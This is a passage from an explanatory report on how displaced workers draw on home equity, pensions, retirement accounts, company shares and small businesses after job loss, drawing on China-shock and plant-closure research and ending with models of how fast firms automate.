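ρ is the share of the shortfall that will remain a year later, and β is how much people value next year's spending compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, someone who is $1,000 short this year should borrow $962 if half the shortfall will remain next year, $735 if 90 percent will and $202 if 99 percent will. If the loss is permanent, they should borrow nothing and cut their spending by the full $1,000.

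Import competition turned out to be close to permanent for many workers, so under the rule they should have borrowed very little.

Some of the borrowers may have been right about their prospects. Debt rose most among middle-aged people with fairly good credit scores in better-off, better-educated areas, and earlier research found that educated, well-paid workers recovered fastest from import competition. But the differences between groups were only weakly significant.

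Other borrowers were probably too optimistic about finding new work. The Health and Retirement Study, a US survey of older people, asks workers how likely they would be to find an equally good job in the same line of work within a few months if they lost theirs. In the least exposed third of zones, workers put the chance at 47 percent on average, and 44 percent of those who stopped working between 2000 and 2002 had a job again by 2004. In the most exposed third, workers put the chance at 49 percent, but only 34 percent of those who stopped working had a job again by 2004.

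The comparison is rough. The survey question is about finding an equally good job within months, but the outcome is having any job about two years later, which should be easier. This difference suggests that people were more overoptimistic than the comparison shows. But some of these older people may have chosen to retire, which would mean they were less overoptimistic. The survey also can't show whether the most hopeful people were the ones who borrowed.

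Workers displaced by AI could easily make the same mistake, because someone in a shrinking occupation goes through a layoff, a few months of searching and then a worse offer, as anyone might in an ordinary recession.

### What happened when prices fell

After 2007, Chinese imports kept growing and exposed zones kept losing income, but their residents no longer took on more debt than people elsewhere. Barrot and colleagues attribute this to the fall in house prices, which left owners with less to borrow against during the recession, when many more people needed that cushion.

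Owners still owed the earlier debts. Between 2007 and 2011, people in zones one standard deviation more exposed were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to face foreclosure, against an average of 3.9 percent, and about 0.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage, against an average of 11.5 percent. Their credit scores also did worse. The damage was greatest where building is hard, which is also where owners had extracted the most equity.

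These increases are modest for a period when millions of Americans defaulted for other reasons, and part of the increase would have happened without the earlier borrowing because exposed workers also had lower incomes. Still, the pattern fits the idea that borrowing against home equity cushioned the loss for several years and then left some families more vulnerable.

### Why house prices follow local jobs

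When a town grows, builders add homes, which keeps prices from rising far above the cost of building. Houses last for many decades, so when a town shrinks, there are fewer buyers for the same number of homes, and prices can fall well below that cost.

Demand for houses in a town can fall even if no one leaves, because people on lower wages can pay less for a house and fewer newcomers arrive. Both happened in the US zones exposed to Chinese imports. Robots may also drive people out. Bekhtiar (2025), in *Robotization, internal migration, and rural decline*, attributes to robots about a quarter of net rural-to-urban migration over the period he examined. Those who left were mainly young people and people with low or medium skills, who might otherwise have become first-time buyers.

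House prices grew more slowly in American factory areas. *Location, Location, Location* (Jaimovich, Terry and Vincent, 2020) uses tens of millions of home sales to compare commuting zones by how much manufacturing they had in 2000. Between 2001 and 2006, annual price growth was about 3.1 percentage points lower in a zone at the 75th percentile for manufacturing than in one at the 25th.

The gap was 4.6 percentage points a year for the lowest-priced third of homes and 3.0 for the highest-priced third. If a $100,000 house in the lowest-priced third gained 8 percent a year in the area with less manufacturing, it would be worth $146,900 after five years, and its counterpart in the factory area would be worth $118,200. By 2015 expensive homes in factory areas had caught up, but the cheapest had not. Jaimovich and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which factory workers live disproportionately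 in cheaper homes, so the people whose wages suffered most also owned the homes that gained least. They do not claim that the loss of manufacturing caused the whole gap.

Estimates for Chinese imports alone are less consistent. Hoffmann and Ruslanova (2019), in *Masking the Truth or Softening the Blow*, found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered a state's annual house price growth by 0.85 percentage points from 1991 to 2007. Barrot and colleagues found no relation between shipping costs and house prices from 1999 to 2007. The two studies cover different years and measure exposure differently, and a national housing boom raised prices almost everywhere for part of the time. Imports probably slowed price growth in exposed places, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

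### How weaker house prices cost more jobs

Lower house prices can in turn lead to more job losses. Owners who feel poorer or can't borrow spend less at local businesses, and builders have less reason to build. Xu, Ma and Feenstra (2019) estimated the size of this effect in *Magnification of the 'China Shock' Through the U.S. Housing Market* by adding local house prices to the standard comparison of commuting zones. If imports destroyed jobs only by competing with factories, adding house prices should hardly change the estimated effect of imports.

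Including housing in the analysis reduced the measured effect of imports on manufacturing jobs by 20 to 25 percent. Applied to the original estimate of 600 lost factory jobs, that would mean about 450 to 480 were lost through direct competition and the rest were linked to housing. Nearly all of the effect on construction jobs came through housing.

To separate the effect of house prices on jobs from the reverse effect, Xu and colleagues predicted prices from terrain and from sudden jumps in local prices, which they treated as a sign of speculation. Local layoffs don't cause either. Imports don't account for all of the 20 to 25 percent, because house prices also varied for reasons unrelated to China. Xu and colleagues note that ignoring this variation would overstate the damage from imports. In a separate calculation, the indirect effect through housing was about a fifth of the direct effect,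 measured by how much of the variation in factory and construction jobs each explains.

The same economists suggest that housing may help explain why the United States suffered more than Germany. The estimated effect on factory jobs is 0.60 percentage points in the United States, while a similar estimate for Germany is about 0.14. Germany also gained many jobs from exports, so housing is probably only part of the explanation.

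Banks can spread the damage too. *Trade shocks and credit reallocation* (Federico, Hassan and Rappoport, 2025) found that banks with many loans to firms competing with China had more bad loans and then cut lending to all their business customers, including those in unaffected industries. Those firms employed fewer people as a result. A homeowner can therefore lose a job to import competition even if her employer doesn't compete with imports.

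### Easier credit softened the shock

Homeowners who can borrow can keep spending, which supports local shops, builders and house prices. Outside banks can bring in money from places the shock did not hit. American states opened their banking markets to outside banks at different times, mostly in the 1980s. Hoffmann and Ruslanova used these differences in timing to compare states where banks had long been connected to the rest of the country with states where they had not.

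In the average state, $1,000 of extra imports per worker slowed the growth of mortgage lending by 1.18 percentage points a year. Opening the banking market ten years earlier reduced that slowdown by 0.7 points. It also reduced the 0.85-point slowdown in house prices by about 0.6 points and removed most of the slowdown in wages and personal income. It did not save factory jobs, but more people found work in real estate and other local services. The published version, *Softening the Blow* (Hoffmann and Habibulina, 2024), adds bank-level data showing that banks operating in many places responded more readily when households wanted to borrow.

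This is good evidence that credit helped up to 2007, but the data stop just before house prices collapsed. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016) argue that the housing boom of those years was largely independent of trade and temporarily hid the loss of factory work, mainly by creating construction jobs. If so, some of the spending and employment that credit supported was bound to disappear. Both accounts can be partly right, because Hoffmann and Ruslanova claim only that the China shock explains some of the rise in house prices.

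Borrowing against a home may also help people find better work. *Household Liquidity Constraints and Labor Market Outcomes* (He and le Maire, 2023) examines a 1992 reform that first let Danish homeowners borrow against their homes for any purpose. Owners short of cash took on more debt, and their earnings then grew faster, though fewer of them were employed. Some moved to higher-paying jobs and some invested in training. But the reform applied to all homeowners, not just those who had recently lost a job and might have struggled to get a loan.

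Chinese families, by contrast, made up for some of their lost income by saving less and working more. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it also had to cut its own tariffs, which exposed some of its cities to foreign competition. *How Do Households Adjust to Tariff Liberalization*, by Dai, Huang and Zhang, compares 179 Chinese cities from 1999 to 2008. For each percentage point by which a city's average tariff fell, wages fell by 1.8 percent relative to other cities, household income per person by 1.2 percent and spending per person by 1.0 percent. Income averaged 11,200 yuan per person a year and spending 7,400, so families lost about 134 yuan of income per person and cut spending by 74 yuan, covering a little under half of the loss by saving less. Wage income per person would have fallen 15 to 30 percent more if women and older people had not taken on extra work. Government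 payments did not rise.

A parent's house can lower a displaced worker's rent even if nobody sells it or borrows against it, whatever its market price. Each percentage point of tariff cuts raised the share of households in which adult children lived with their parents by 0.5 percentage points. The increase came only in households headed by someone aged 50 or over, which suggests that children were moving in with their parents and not the reverse.

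### Why lenders refuse people without jobs

According to *The Marginal Propensity to Extract Housing Wealth* (Mezza, Ringo and Sommer, 2025), American households own about $30 trillion of home equity, which is "quite illiquid".

Before lenders let an owner borrow against a home, they compare the total debt with the home's value, so that they can recover their money in a sale, and the monthly payments with the borrower's income. A layoff makes an applicant fail the income check even if the home is worth enough to pass the first.

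The invented family from earlier has a $300,000 home and a $180,000 mortgage. In this example, the layoff cuts its income from $5,000 to $3,000 a month, and it wants to borrow another $60,000. The mortgage costs $1,138 a month at 6.5 percent over 30 years, and the new loan would cost $502 a month at 8 percent over 20 years. Together, the payments equal 33 percent of the old income and 55 percent of the new one. A lender that caps payments at 43 percent of income would have approved the loan the month before the layoff but would refuse it the month after.

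DeFusco and Mondragon (2020) showed that income checks can keep unemployed homeowners from refinancing. They studied a rule change by the Federal Housing Administration, a US agency that insures mortgages, which shut unemployed borrowers out of refinancing and raised upfront costs for others. Refinancing dropped sharply, especially among people likely to be unemployed. Refinancing would have lowered monthly payments for many of them, so the rule kept help from people at the most risk of missing payments.

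Barrot and colleagues found the same obstacle in regions hit by imports. Lenders rejected a larger share of refinancing applications in the more exposed zones, even during the boom.

Homeowners who arrange credit before a layoff avoid the income check, and Braxton and colleagues found that lenders mostly left such credit in place. But lenders have more reason to freeze a home equity line when house prices are falling.

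### When a home cushions and when it adds to the loss

The table uses an invented family to show how price falls and earlier borrowing interact. It assumes that selling costs 6 percent of the price and that lenders allow total debt of up to 80 percent of a home's value. The last column shows the same family if it had already borrowed and spent $60,000.

| Fall in house price | Cash from a sale, owing $180,000 | Largest new loan, owing $180,000 | Cash from a sale, owing $240,000 |
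|---|---|---|---|
| None | $102,000 | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| 10% | $73,800 | $36,000 | $13,800 |
| 20% | $45,600 | $12,000 | −$14,400 |
| 30% | $17,400 | None | −$42,600 |

As a home's price falls, a family loses the ability to borrow against it well before losing all its equity. After a 25 percent fall, the family would still get $31,500 from a sale but could not take out a new loan against the home, even if the earner still had a job.

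The last column also shows how job loss and low equity lead to default. A family that can't make its payments but has equity can sell the house, repay the loan and keep what remains. A family that owes more than the house is worth but still has its wages can usually keep paying, and most have good reason to, because they would lose their home and damage their credit if they defaulted. A family with neither wages nor equity can't pay and can't sell without finding extra cash. Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2025), in *The Risks and Rewards of Homeownership*, point out that homeowners can quickly lose equity in a downturn and can also lose income or work. Both may happen in the same year when a large local employer closes.

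With $240,000 owed, a fall of about 15 percent in the home's price would eliminate the family's equity, compared with 36 percent under the original mortgage.

The risk of the earlier loan comes from spending the money, since borrowing alone doesn't make the family poorer. If the $60,000 were still in the bank, it would cover the $14,400 shortfall after a 20 percent fall in price. The $502 payment raises the family's monthly gap from $1,500 to about $2,000, so the loan lasts 30 months. If the earner is back on the old pay by then, the family has kept its house and way of life, and has 17 more years of payments that it can afford. If the new job pays much less, the family has the same gap as before, a larger debt and perhaps a house that is harder to sell.

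A home therefore works best as a cushion when its owner's job loss is temporary, few neighbors have lost work at the same time, and the owner arranged credit before the layoff. An accountant laid off in a large city with many kinds of employer may meet all three conditions, but in a town built around one company's back office she may meet none. The price of her house there will depend heavily on that company, whatever AI does to house prices nationally. If she suspects her occupation is shrinking for good, selling early is often safer than borrowing to stay, although it means leaving a house she may have spent 20 years paying for.

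### Robots and home values

No study seems to have examined how robots changed the home equity or mortgage debts of American households, and research on robots and house prices is scarce. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that in Chinese cities, one more robot per 10,000 workers, as predicted by their method, raised local house prices by about 3 percent. Robots attracted highly skilled workers, who bid up prices, and the way Chinese cities raise money from land added to the increase.

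Automation can enrich the place where it happens, whereas import competition had the opposite effect in most American factory areas. Imports move production elsewhere, but a factory full of robots stays and may need engineers. When automation does enrich a city, homeowners gain, including displaced workers who already own homes there, while displaced renters face higher rents on lower pay.

American evidence on robots covers only commercial buildings. Wheaton and Ren (2019), in *Robots, Automation and the demand for Industrial Space*, compared 44 large urban areas between 1990 and 2007. An extra 1.37 robots per thousand workers (one standard deviation) was associated with 10 percentage points less growth in inflation-adjusted factory and warehouse rents, and with slower growth in construction. Automated factories seem to need less floor space, so this result is weak evidence about homes,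 where prices depend on how many people want to live nearby and what they earn.

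## Pensions and business ownership in plant closures and company failures

Regional comparisons are of little use for studying pensions and company shares, because their value usually depends much more on one employer or the whole stock market than on the local economy. Most of the evidence comes from the records of failed companies and from retirement accounts.

### Studebaker's pensions

The carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 and soon ended the defined-benefit pension plan for its hourly workers. The plan did not have enough money to pay everyone. About 3,600 older workers received full pensions, according to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the US agency that now insures private pensions. Roughly 4,000 active workers, many with decades of service, got about 15 percent of what they had expected. Nearly 3,000 workers under 40 got nothing,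 according to the Department of Labor's *Studebaker plant closes*.

The cutoff for a full pension was age 60, so a 59-year-old could lose his job and most of his pension in the same month, while a colleague one year older received his in full.

Studebaker had already ended the pension plan for its former Packard workers in 1958, and they got even less than the South Bend workers did (Wooten 2001, *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*). The United Auto Workers union then drew up a proposal for insuring pensions, so it was ready to use the South Bend closure to press for a law. Congress passed one in 1974, which created PBGC.

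### Bethlehem Steel and the limits of pension insurance

When an insured plan fails, PBGC takes over its assets and pays the pensions, up to limits set by law. In fiscal year 2025 it paid monthly benefits to 908,651 people in failed single-employer plans, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

One of the largest pension plan failures was at Bethlehem Steel, whose plan ended in December 2002. According to GAO's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2003), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, the plan was nearly fully funded in 1999, but three years later PBGC, the federal pension insurer, estimated that it would lose $3.7 billion on the plan. A sharp fall in share prices had reduced the assets of several large plans, and a fall in interest rates had raised the cost of ending them.

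A hypothetical pension plan that owes $1,000 a year for 20 years needs $11,470 today if it can earn 6 percent, and $13,590 if it can earn only 4 percent. If the plan holds exactly $11,470, and in a recession rates fall from 6 to 4 percent while its investments lose a fifth of their value, it goes from fully funded to 68 percent funded. A healthy employer would make up the difference over several years, but a steelmaker that is losing money in the same recession can't. The pension and the employer therefore share a good deal of risk even if the pension owns no shares in the employer.

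PBGC (2019) examined 500 pension plans that failed between 1988 and 2012. It covered 1.14 million people with vested pensions, meaning they had worked long enough to keep them. Of these, 84 percent received everything they had earned. The other 16 percent lost an average of 24 percent of their pension's lifetime value. That average gives more weight to large pensions, and the typical cut was smaller.

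| Plan and year it ended | Members | Share with a cut | Average cut for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Airways pilots, 2003 | 5,800 | 90% | 53% |
| United Airlines pilots, 2004 | 14,100 | 70% | 26% |
| United Airlines ground staff, 2005 | 35,800 | 71% | 20% |
| LTV Steel hourly workers, 2002 | 61,300 | 58% | 21% |
| Bethlehem Steel, 2002 | 91,100 | 19% | 22% |
| 490 plans outside the ten with the largest losses | 840,000 | 7% | 14% |

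About four in five Bethlehem members lost nothing to the main limits, a far better result than Studebaker's active workers had. Insurance very probably explains the difference, since PBGC had to add billions of dollars that the plan lacked.

Ten plans account for 89 percent of the value people lost in the 500 failures. People remember closures that went badly, so the famous cases show how much a worker can lose, and in what order, but not how likely the loss is. PBGC's study is less open to this problem because it includes hundreds of little-known failures. But it still covers only failed plans, and most plans that end have enough money to pay everyone.

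Three limits explain nearly all the cuts. The best known caps the yearly pension at $93,477 for someone who starts drawing it at 65 from a plan that ends in 2026. The cap will be 4.16 percent higher for plans that end in 2027 (PBGC, 2026). It is much lower for people who start earlier. In 2019 it was $67,295 at 65 but $43,742 at 60, and the lower cap mattered most to highly paid pilots.

PBGC also leaves out much of any recent increase in benefits. It covers none of an increase made in the plan's last year. For older increases, it normally covers 20 percent for each full year they were in effect, reaching the full amount after five years. If a union won an extra $200 a month two and a half years before the plan failed, PBGC would pay $80 of it. This limit affected more people than any other, but the average loss was only 12 percent. The remaining limit applies to early retirement.

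Active workers did worst, with 30 percent of them taking pension cuts that averaged 30 percent, compared with 19 percent of retirees, whose cuts averaged 19 percent. The cap is lower for younger people, and by law the plan's own money goes first to those who could have retired at least three years earlier. As a result, the people who lose their jobs when a company fails are also the most likely to lose part of their pension.

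The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) doesn't cover health benefits, and Bethlehem Steel stopped paying for health insurance for about 95,000 retirees and dependents in 2003. PBGC also takes a long time to work out each person's pension, and retirees receive estimated payments in the meantime. In August 2011, more than eight years after it took over Bethlehem's plan, it still had about 600 final decisions to issue.

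Even a pension that pays in full is worth less to someone who loses a job in mid-career. Suppose a plan pays 1.5 percent of final salary for each year of service. A worker on $60,000 who stays from 25 to 65 retires on $36,000 a year in today's money, if her pay keeps up with prices. If she loses the job at 50, the plan will pay her $22,500 a year from 65, but 15 years of 3 percent inflation would cut its buying power to about $14,400, which is 60 percent less than if she had stayed. Nassal, who follows German workers from job loss to retirement, notes that losing a job can reduce pension benefits as well as earnings.

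### Early retirement and disability benefits

A defined-benefit pension can cushion an older worker very well if the plan lets her draw it early. Steel and car companies often paid early retirees a supplement until they qualified for Social Security, the US public pension. Some plans also let people retire at any age on a full pension after 30 years of service.

PBGC guarantees these early payments only up to the monthly amount the worker would get at the plan's normal retirement age. In one of its examples, a woman has earned a pension of $1,000 a month starting at 65. If she retires at 60, the plan pays her $750 a month, plus a $400 supplement until she is 62. After the plan fails, PBGC pays her $1,000 instead of $1,150 until she is 62 and $750 after that. In the 500 plans, cuts of this type cost 44,000 people an average of $24,800 each. Since 2006, the five-year rule has also applied to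 special benefits triggered by a plant shutdown. If the company fails within a year of closing the plant, the insurance does not cover those benefits at all.

People without such a plan can claim Social Security at 62, but if their full retirement age is 67, their monthly payment is then 30 percent lower for life.

Chan and Stevens (2001) found that about 75 percent of workers displaced in their fifties returned to work within two years, and that those displaced in their sixties returned less often. Their finding is cited in Kawano and LaLumia (2014), *How Income Changes During Unemployment*, a preliminary paper whose own data are US tax returns from 1999 to 2011 for 16,945 households in which someone began to receive unemployment benefits.

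Some people who don't return to work end up on disability insurance, which pays people whom medical examiners find unable to work. In the tax returns, disability income didn't rise immediately after a job loss but grew over the following years. The delay is partly due to a five-month waiting period and a first decision that takes more than three months on average. Examiners approve about 26 percent of applications at first and 41 percent eventually.

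Regional figures show the same exit from work. In the best-known study of the China shock, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker raised yearly disability payments by about $8 per resident and Social Security retirement benefits by about $10. These sums are small when averaged over the whole population, but people who move onto disability benefits rarely return to work. Disability benefits may be the best option for a 58-year-old machinist with a bad back, but for a 45-year-old they replace a modest part of the old wage and make a later recovery unlikely.

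### How many people cash out their retirement accounts

Workers who leave a job with a defined-contribution account can usually leave the money where it is, move it to another retirement account or withdraw it as cash. Cash withdrawals are generally subject to income tax and, before age 59½, a 10 percent penalty. Wang, Zhai and Lynch (2023), in *Cashing Out Retirement Savings at Job Separation*, found that 41.4 percent of 162,360 people leaving jobs took cash, and most of them emptied the account. In an earlier version with slightly different data, *Generous to a Fault?* (2019), 90 percent of those who took cash emptied their accounts, usually in one withdrawal.

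Other records show lower rates. Vanguard's *Emergency savings protect retirement savings* (2025) reports that a third of people leaving jobs take their balance as cash, and that the rate is 10 to 15 percentage points higher for hourly workers than for salaried workers with similar yearly incomes. Older workers cash out less. Armour, Hurd and Rohwedder's *Trends in Pension Cash-Out at Job Change* (2017) follows Americans for eight years from their early fifties. Those who left a job cashed out 14 percent of their defined-contribution accounts in the group starting in 1992, and 24 percent in the group starting in 2004, which went through the Great Recession.

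None of these figures is a rate for displaced workers, because Wang and colleagues could not tell layoffs from resignations, and someone who resigns usually has another wage. Money trouble raises the cash-out rate. Among the older workers, 19 percent of those leaving a job with a pension cashed out, compared with 36 percent of those who lost health insurance and 55 percent of those who fell behind on a mortgage.

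Some of the reasons people cash out their retirement accounts have little to do with need. One may be the way employers contribute. Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to cash out when their employer had put in a larger share of the balance, apparently because they saw the account as a rainy-day fund. They estimated that raising the employer's matching rate by half would make cashing out 14.5 percent more likely. A large layoff can also require the employer to let workers keep all of its contributions, including any they had not yet worked long enough to earn, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). And people who had borrowed from their account may have to repay the loan at once, which industry experts told GAO can lead to early withdrawals.

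Most of the accounts people cash out are small, which limits how much of a wage they can replace. In the 2004 group, 35 percent of cashed-out defined-contribution accounts held less than $5,000, and four fifths held less than $50,000. In the tax returns, withdrawals from retirement accounts rose more after a job loss than any other income except unemployment benefits, especially among people over 40. But unemployment benefits replaced about 32 percent of the household's lost wages, while all other taxable income, including these withdrawals, replaced only about 9 percent. Tax returns don't include bank savings or help from relatives, so the total cushion was larger.

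Zheng and Roll, who surveyed 2,923 people during the pandemic, concluded that emergency savings reduce the need for early withdrawals from retirement accounts after a loss of income, according to WashU's *COVID-19 job losses impacted early withdrawal from retirement accounts*. People with jobs are also drawing on these accounts more. In 2025, 6 percent of members of Vanguard's plans took a hardship withdrawal, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to CBS News.

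### What cashing out costs in later life

Cashing out harms a person's retirement only if the money is spent on things that don't last. Among older people who cashed out a defined-benefit pension in the 1990s, more than half of the uses they reported were saving or investing. In the 2004 group, 29 percent of reported uses were saving or investing, 38 percent were paying off debts, and 31 percent were spending. Paying off a credit card that charges 20 percent interest can be a good use of retirement money even after the early-withdrawal penalty.

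Armour and colleagues found that retirees who had cashed out a pension had an average household income of $23,600 in 2012, against $33,900 for all retirees who had left a job at some point. Most of this 30 percent gap already existed in 1992, when the first group's income was 23 percent lower. Some of the growth since then must come from the illnesses and mortgage problems that led people to cash out.

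For a fairer test, Armour and colleagues used the fact that only some defined-benefit plans offered a lump sum, which workers probably didn't consider when they took the job. Of the people whose plans offered one, 17 percent cashed out, compared with 10.5 percent of the others. Twenty years later the two groups had about the same wealth and income. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if every cash-out had cost a household $50,000, the 6.5-point difference would have lowered the group's average wealth by only $3,250, which would be impossible to see in an average of more than $500,000.

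The cost is probably larger for young workers, whom this research leaves out, because their money would have had longer to grow. Wang and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that 40 cents of every dollar Americans put into these accounts comes out before age 55, and that early withdrawals could reduce retirement wealth by about a quarter over 30 years.

### When Australia and Chile opened pension accounts

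In 2020 two countries with large private pension systems let people withdraw savings early. Australia let people who had lost work or a good part of their hours withdraw up to A$10,000 by June and another A$10,000 by December, free of tax. Applicants declared themselves eligible. About three million people withdrew roughly A$36 billion.

Evidence conflicts on how people spent the money. In official surveys, they mostly reported using it for household bills, mortgages, debts and savings. Early in the program, the consultancy AlphaBeta and the credit bureau illion examined bank records, which suggested that about 40 percent of those withdrawing had no fall in income and that nearly two thirds of the extra spending went on things such as clothing, restaurants and gambling. Steven Hamilton and colleagues, using larger sets of records, estimated that people spent at least two fifths of the money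 within eight weeks. The bank records are the better guide to how quickly people spent the money, but neither source shows what a particular dollar paid for. Someone who pays rent from the withdrawal and buys clothes with their remaining wages can truthfully report spending the money on rent.

A 30-year-old who withdrew the full A$20,000 would have about A$85,000 less in savings at 67, in today's money, assuming a real return of 4 percent. The loss of retirement income would be smaller, because Australia's public pension pays more to people with fewer assets, at taxpayers' expense.

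Chile's Congress went much further, letting every member of the pension system, with or without a loss of income, withdraw 10 percent of their balance in July 2020, again in December and a third time in April 2021. People with small balances could take everything. More than 10 million people took part in the first round. The three rounds together paid out about $50 billion, close to a fifth of the country's yearly output, and left several million people with empty accounts.

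The withdrawals also affected people who had not lost work. Pension funds had to sell assets quickly, and Chile's central bank stepped in to keep markets working. Household spending then grew much faster than supply, and the central bank named this as one cause of inflation, which passed 14 percent in August 2022. Government aid and world prices contributed too, so nobody can say exactly how much the withdrawals added. Inflation reduces the value of wages and bank balances, including those of people who made no withdrawals.

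Both programs got cash to people within days or weeks, but they were poorly targeted at workers who had lost their jobs. People with the smallest accounts could withdraw the least before emptying them.

### Shares in one's own employer

At the end of 2000, shares in Enron, a Houston energy company, made up about 58 percent of the assets in its employees' 401(k) plan. The company made its matching contributions in its own shares, which workers generally could not sell before they turned 50, and many workers bought more with their own contributions. The share price peaked at around $90 in August 2000 and fell by almost 99 percent in 2001. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December and dismissed about 4,000 people the next day.

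An employee with $100,000 in Enron's retirement plan and the average mix of investments would have lost about $57,000 on the Enron shares alone. The loss had little to do with Houston's economy or the stock market. A change of plan administrator made the losses worse by preventing employees from selling for about two weeks that autumn while the price kept falling.

Pension insurance does not cover defined-contribution accounts, so Enron workers did not get their full balances back, although lawsuits later recovered some of the money. A 2006 law lets workers sell employer shares bought with their own contributions at any time, and shares contributed by the employer after three years of service. Company shares also fell from about 19 percent of 401(k) assets in 1999 to around 5 percent in recent years. Enron shows how a concentrated holding can harm a family, but it does not represent the typical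 account today.

Owning more of the company does not remove the risk. In 1994, United Airlines pilots, machinists and some other staff accepted lower pay in return for 55 percent of the company. The airline went bankrupt in December 2002, the shares became nearly worthless, and the pension plans failed soon afterwards. A pilot could lose both the value of the shares and, on average, a quarter of a pension.

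### Whether employee ownership prevents layoffs

Employee ownership may make layoffs less likely, and so reduce the need for a cushion. In the 2010 US General Social Survey, 2.6 percent of workers who owned stock in their company through an employee plan reported a layoff in the past year, compared with 12.1 percent of other private-sector workers.

The gap is too wide for employee ownership to have caused all of it. Companies that set up employee ownership plans tend to be profitable, and the plans often exclude new and temporary staff, who are usually laid off first. Surveys of current owners also miss people whose company has already failed. Fidan Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse addressed some of these problems by following listed American companies through the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Those with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when unemployment rose or sales fell, though they may still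 have differed from the others in ways the records don't show, such as having better managers.

John Pencavel and colleagues found that pay in Italian worker cooperatives moved more with business conditions than pay in ordinary firms, while employment moved less. Worker-owners seem to accept lower pay so that colleagues can keep their jobs. This helps in a temporary slump, when a small pay cut for everyone can prevent layoffs. If demand for the company's work never recovers, lower pay only delays the layoffs, and by the time they come, the workers' shares may have lost most of their value.

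### Starting a business after a layoff

Some displaced workers start a business to replace the lost job. In Norway, Knut Røed and Jens Fredrik Skogstrøm found that losing a job through a company's failure roughly doubled the chance of becoming an entrepreneur. US evidence is mixed. Fairlie (2013), cited by Kawano and LaLumia, found that between 1996 and 2009 more people started businesses where unemployment was higher, but results for earlier periods differ.

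In the tax returns, self-employment income rose a little in the year of the job loss and kept growing for several years, while most other responses faded sooner. The true increase was probably larger, since people often leave such earnings off their returns. Most households had no self-employment income, so the average doesn't show who gained.

The typical displaced worker probably does not recover the old pay through self-employment. Barton Hamilton found that the median American man in business for ten years earned 35 percent less than he could have expected in a job. Most of the men he studied had chosen self-employment, and people pushed into it by a layoff may well do worse. But for someone whose occupation is disappearing, the available jobs pay less than the old one did, and a business could pay more than those jobs. No research covered here follows displaced workers in self-employment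 long enough to settle this.

A business is also a risky place to keep savings. Only about half of new American businesses survive five years. Owners typically hold most of their private business wealth in a single company, and many have used their homes as collateral to borrow for it.

Local slumps hit small business owners hard because rent and staff costs don't fall with sales. Suppose a shop sells $300,000 of goods a year, pays $150,000 for them and spends another $90,000 on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $60,000. If a nearby employer closes and sales fall by 10 percent, profit falls to $45,000. Small businesses often sell for a few times their yearly profit, so at 2.5 times profit the shop's value drops from $150,000 to $112,500. The owner has lost a quarter of both her income and the value of her main asset, and she may find no buyer at the lower price.

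### Diversified shares

A fund that holds hundreds of companies avoids most of these problems. When Bethlehem Steel failed, it was a tiny part of the American stock market, and a laid-off steelworker with an index fund could sell his shares in a day to buyers with no connection to his town.

A diversified stock fund can still fall just as people lose their jobs. The US stock market lost about half its value in the Great Recession, while unemployment rose to 10 percent. Investors who could wait had recovered their losses by 2013, but someone who had to sell in early 2009 to pay a mortgage missed the recovery. Holding one company's shares is much riskier, because they may never recover, as Enron's did not.

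The bigger problem was that displaced factory workers seldom had much to sell. In 2001, at the start of the China shock, only about half of American families owned any shares, mostly in retirement accounts. The median unemployed person in Gruber's research had financial assets worth about five weeks of pay, so even a doubling or halving of the stock market would have changed their value by a few weeks' pay at most.

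## Models of automation when workers can save and borrow only so much

Well-studied past shocks are an incomplete guide to AI because none combined rapid job losses with a large gain for owners of capital. Import competition and plant closures usually hurt a factory's owners along with its workers. AI could cut the pay of many office workers while raising company profits. Regional comparisons would miss the gain to shareholders.

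Economists study automation with models, which are simplified economies where households earn, spend and save, and firms decide how much work to give to machines. They calibrate a model by choosing its numbers so that it reproduces known facts, such as how many people have no savings. Then they run it with and without automation, or with and without a tax on automation. A model can show which assumptions lead to which results, but it can't prove that something will happen.

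### Why firms may automate too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy with two kinds of occupation. Machines can take over work in one kind, which lowers its wage. Firms need both kinds, so the other becomes more valuable and its wage rises. Workers in the automated occupation want to switch but only occasionally get the chance. Some who switch spend a period out of work or retraining, and all of them permanently lose some productivity because some of their skills don't transfer. In the simplest version of the model, workers have no savings and can't borrow.

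Workers displaced by automation lose income at first and recover part of it as they find new work. They would like to borrow against their higher future income but can't.

Suppose faster automation costs a displaced bookkeeper $1,000 this year, while she is between occupations, and adds $1,100 to her pay next year. A neighbor with savings earning 4 percent interest would accept that trade and be $60 better off next year. The bookkeeper is behind on her rent and would need $1,300 next year to make up for losing $1,000 now, so the same trade leaves her $200 worse off. The firm automates faster anyway because it compares costs and profits at the market interest rate, which reflects how people like the neighbor value money over time.

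If the bookkeeper could pay the neighbor $60 next year to accept a delay, she would still be $140 better off, and the neighbor would lose nothing. Slowing automation can therefore be efficient in the economist's sense, even if the government doesn't care whether the gains go to rich or poor. In the model, the compensation comes through wages. The government taxes automation and discourages some displaced workers from switching occupations, which keeps pay higher in the occupation they would have entered.

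The argument holds only if workers are slow to change jobs and can borrow only so much. If they could borrow freely, the bookkeeper would make the same choice as her neighbor. If they could change jobs at once, their pay might still be lower, but it would not recover later, so they would have no higher future pay to borrow against.

This argument for slowing automation is weaker if most workers displaced by AI never recover much of their pay. A government could still slow automation out of concern for the people who lose, but it would then be giving up some output for the sake of fairness.

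### What a slower pace would gain

Beraja and Zorzi base their estimates on a fuller model in which people have savings, unemployment benefits and ordinary ups and downs in pay, but still can't borrow. They calibrate it to the United States from 1980, when 56 percent of workers had routine jobs that machines could later do. About a third of the model's households live paycheck to paycheck. Workers who change occupation lose 18 percent of their productivity, and wages in automated occupations eventually fall about 36 percent below those in other occupations.

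Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years under the best policy. The tax on new automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax doesn't lower automation in the long run.

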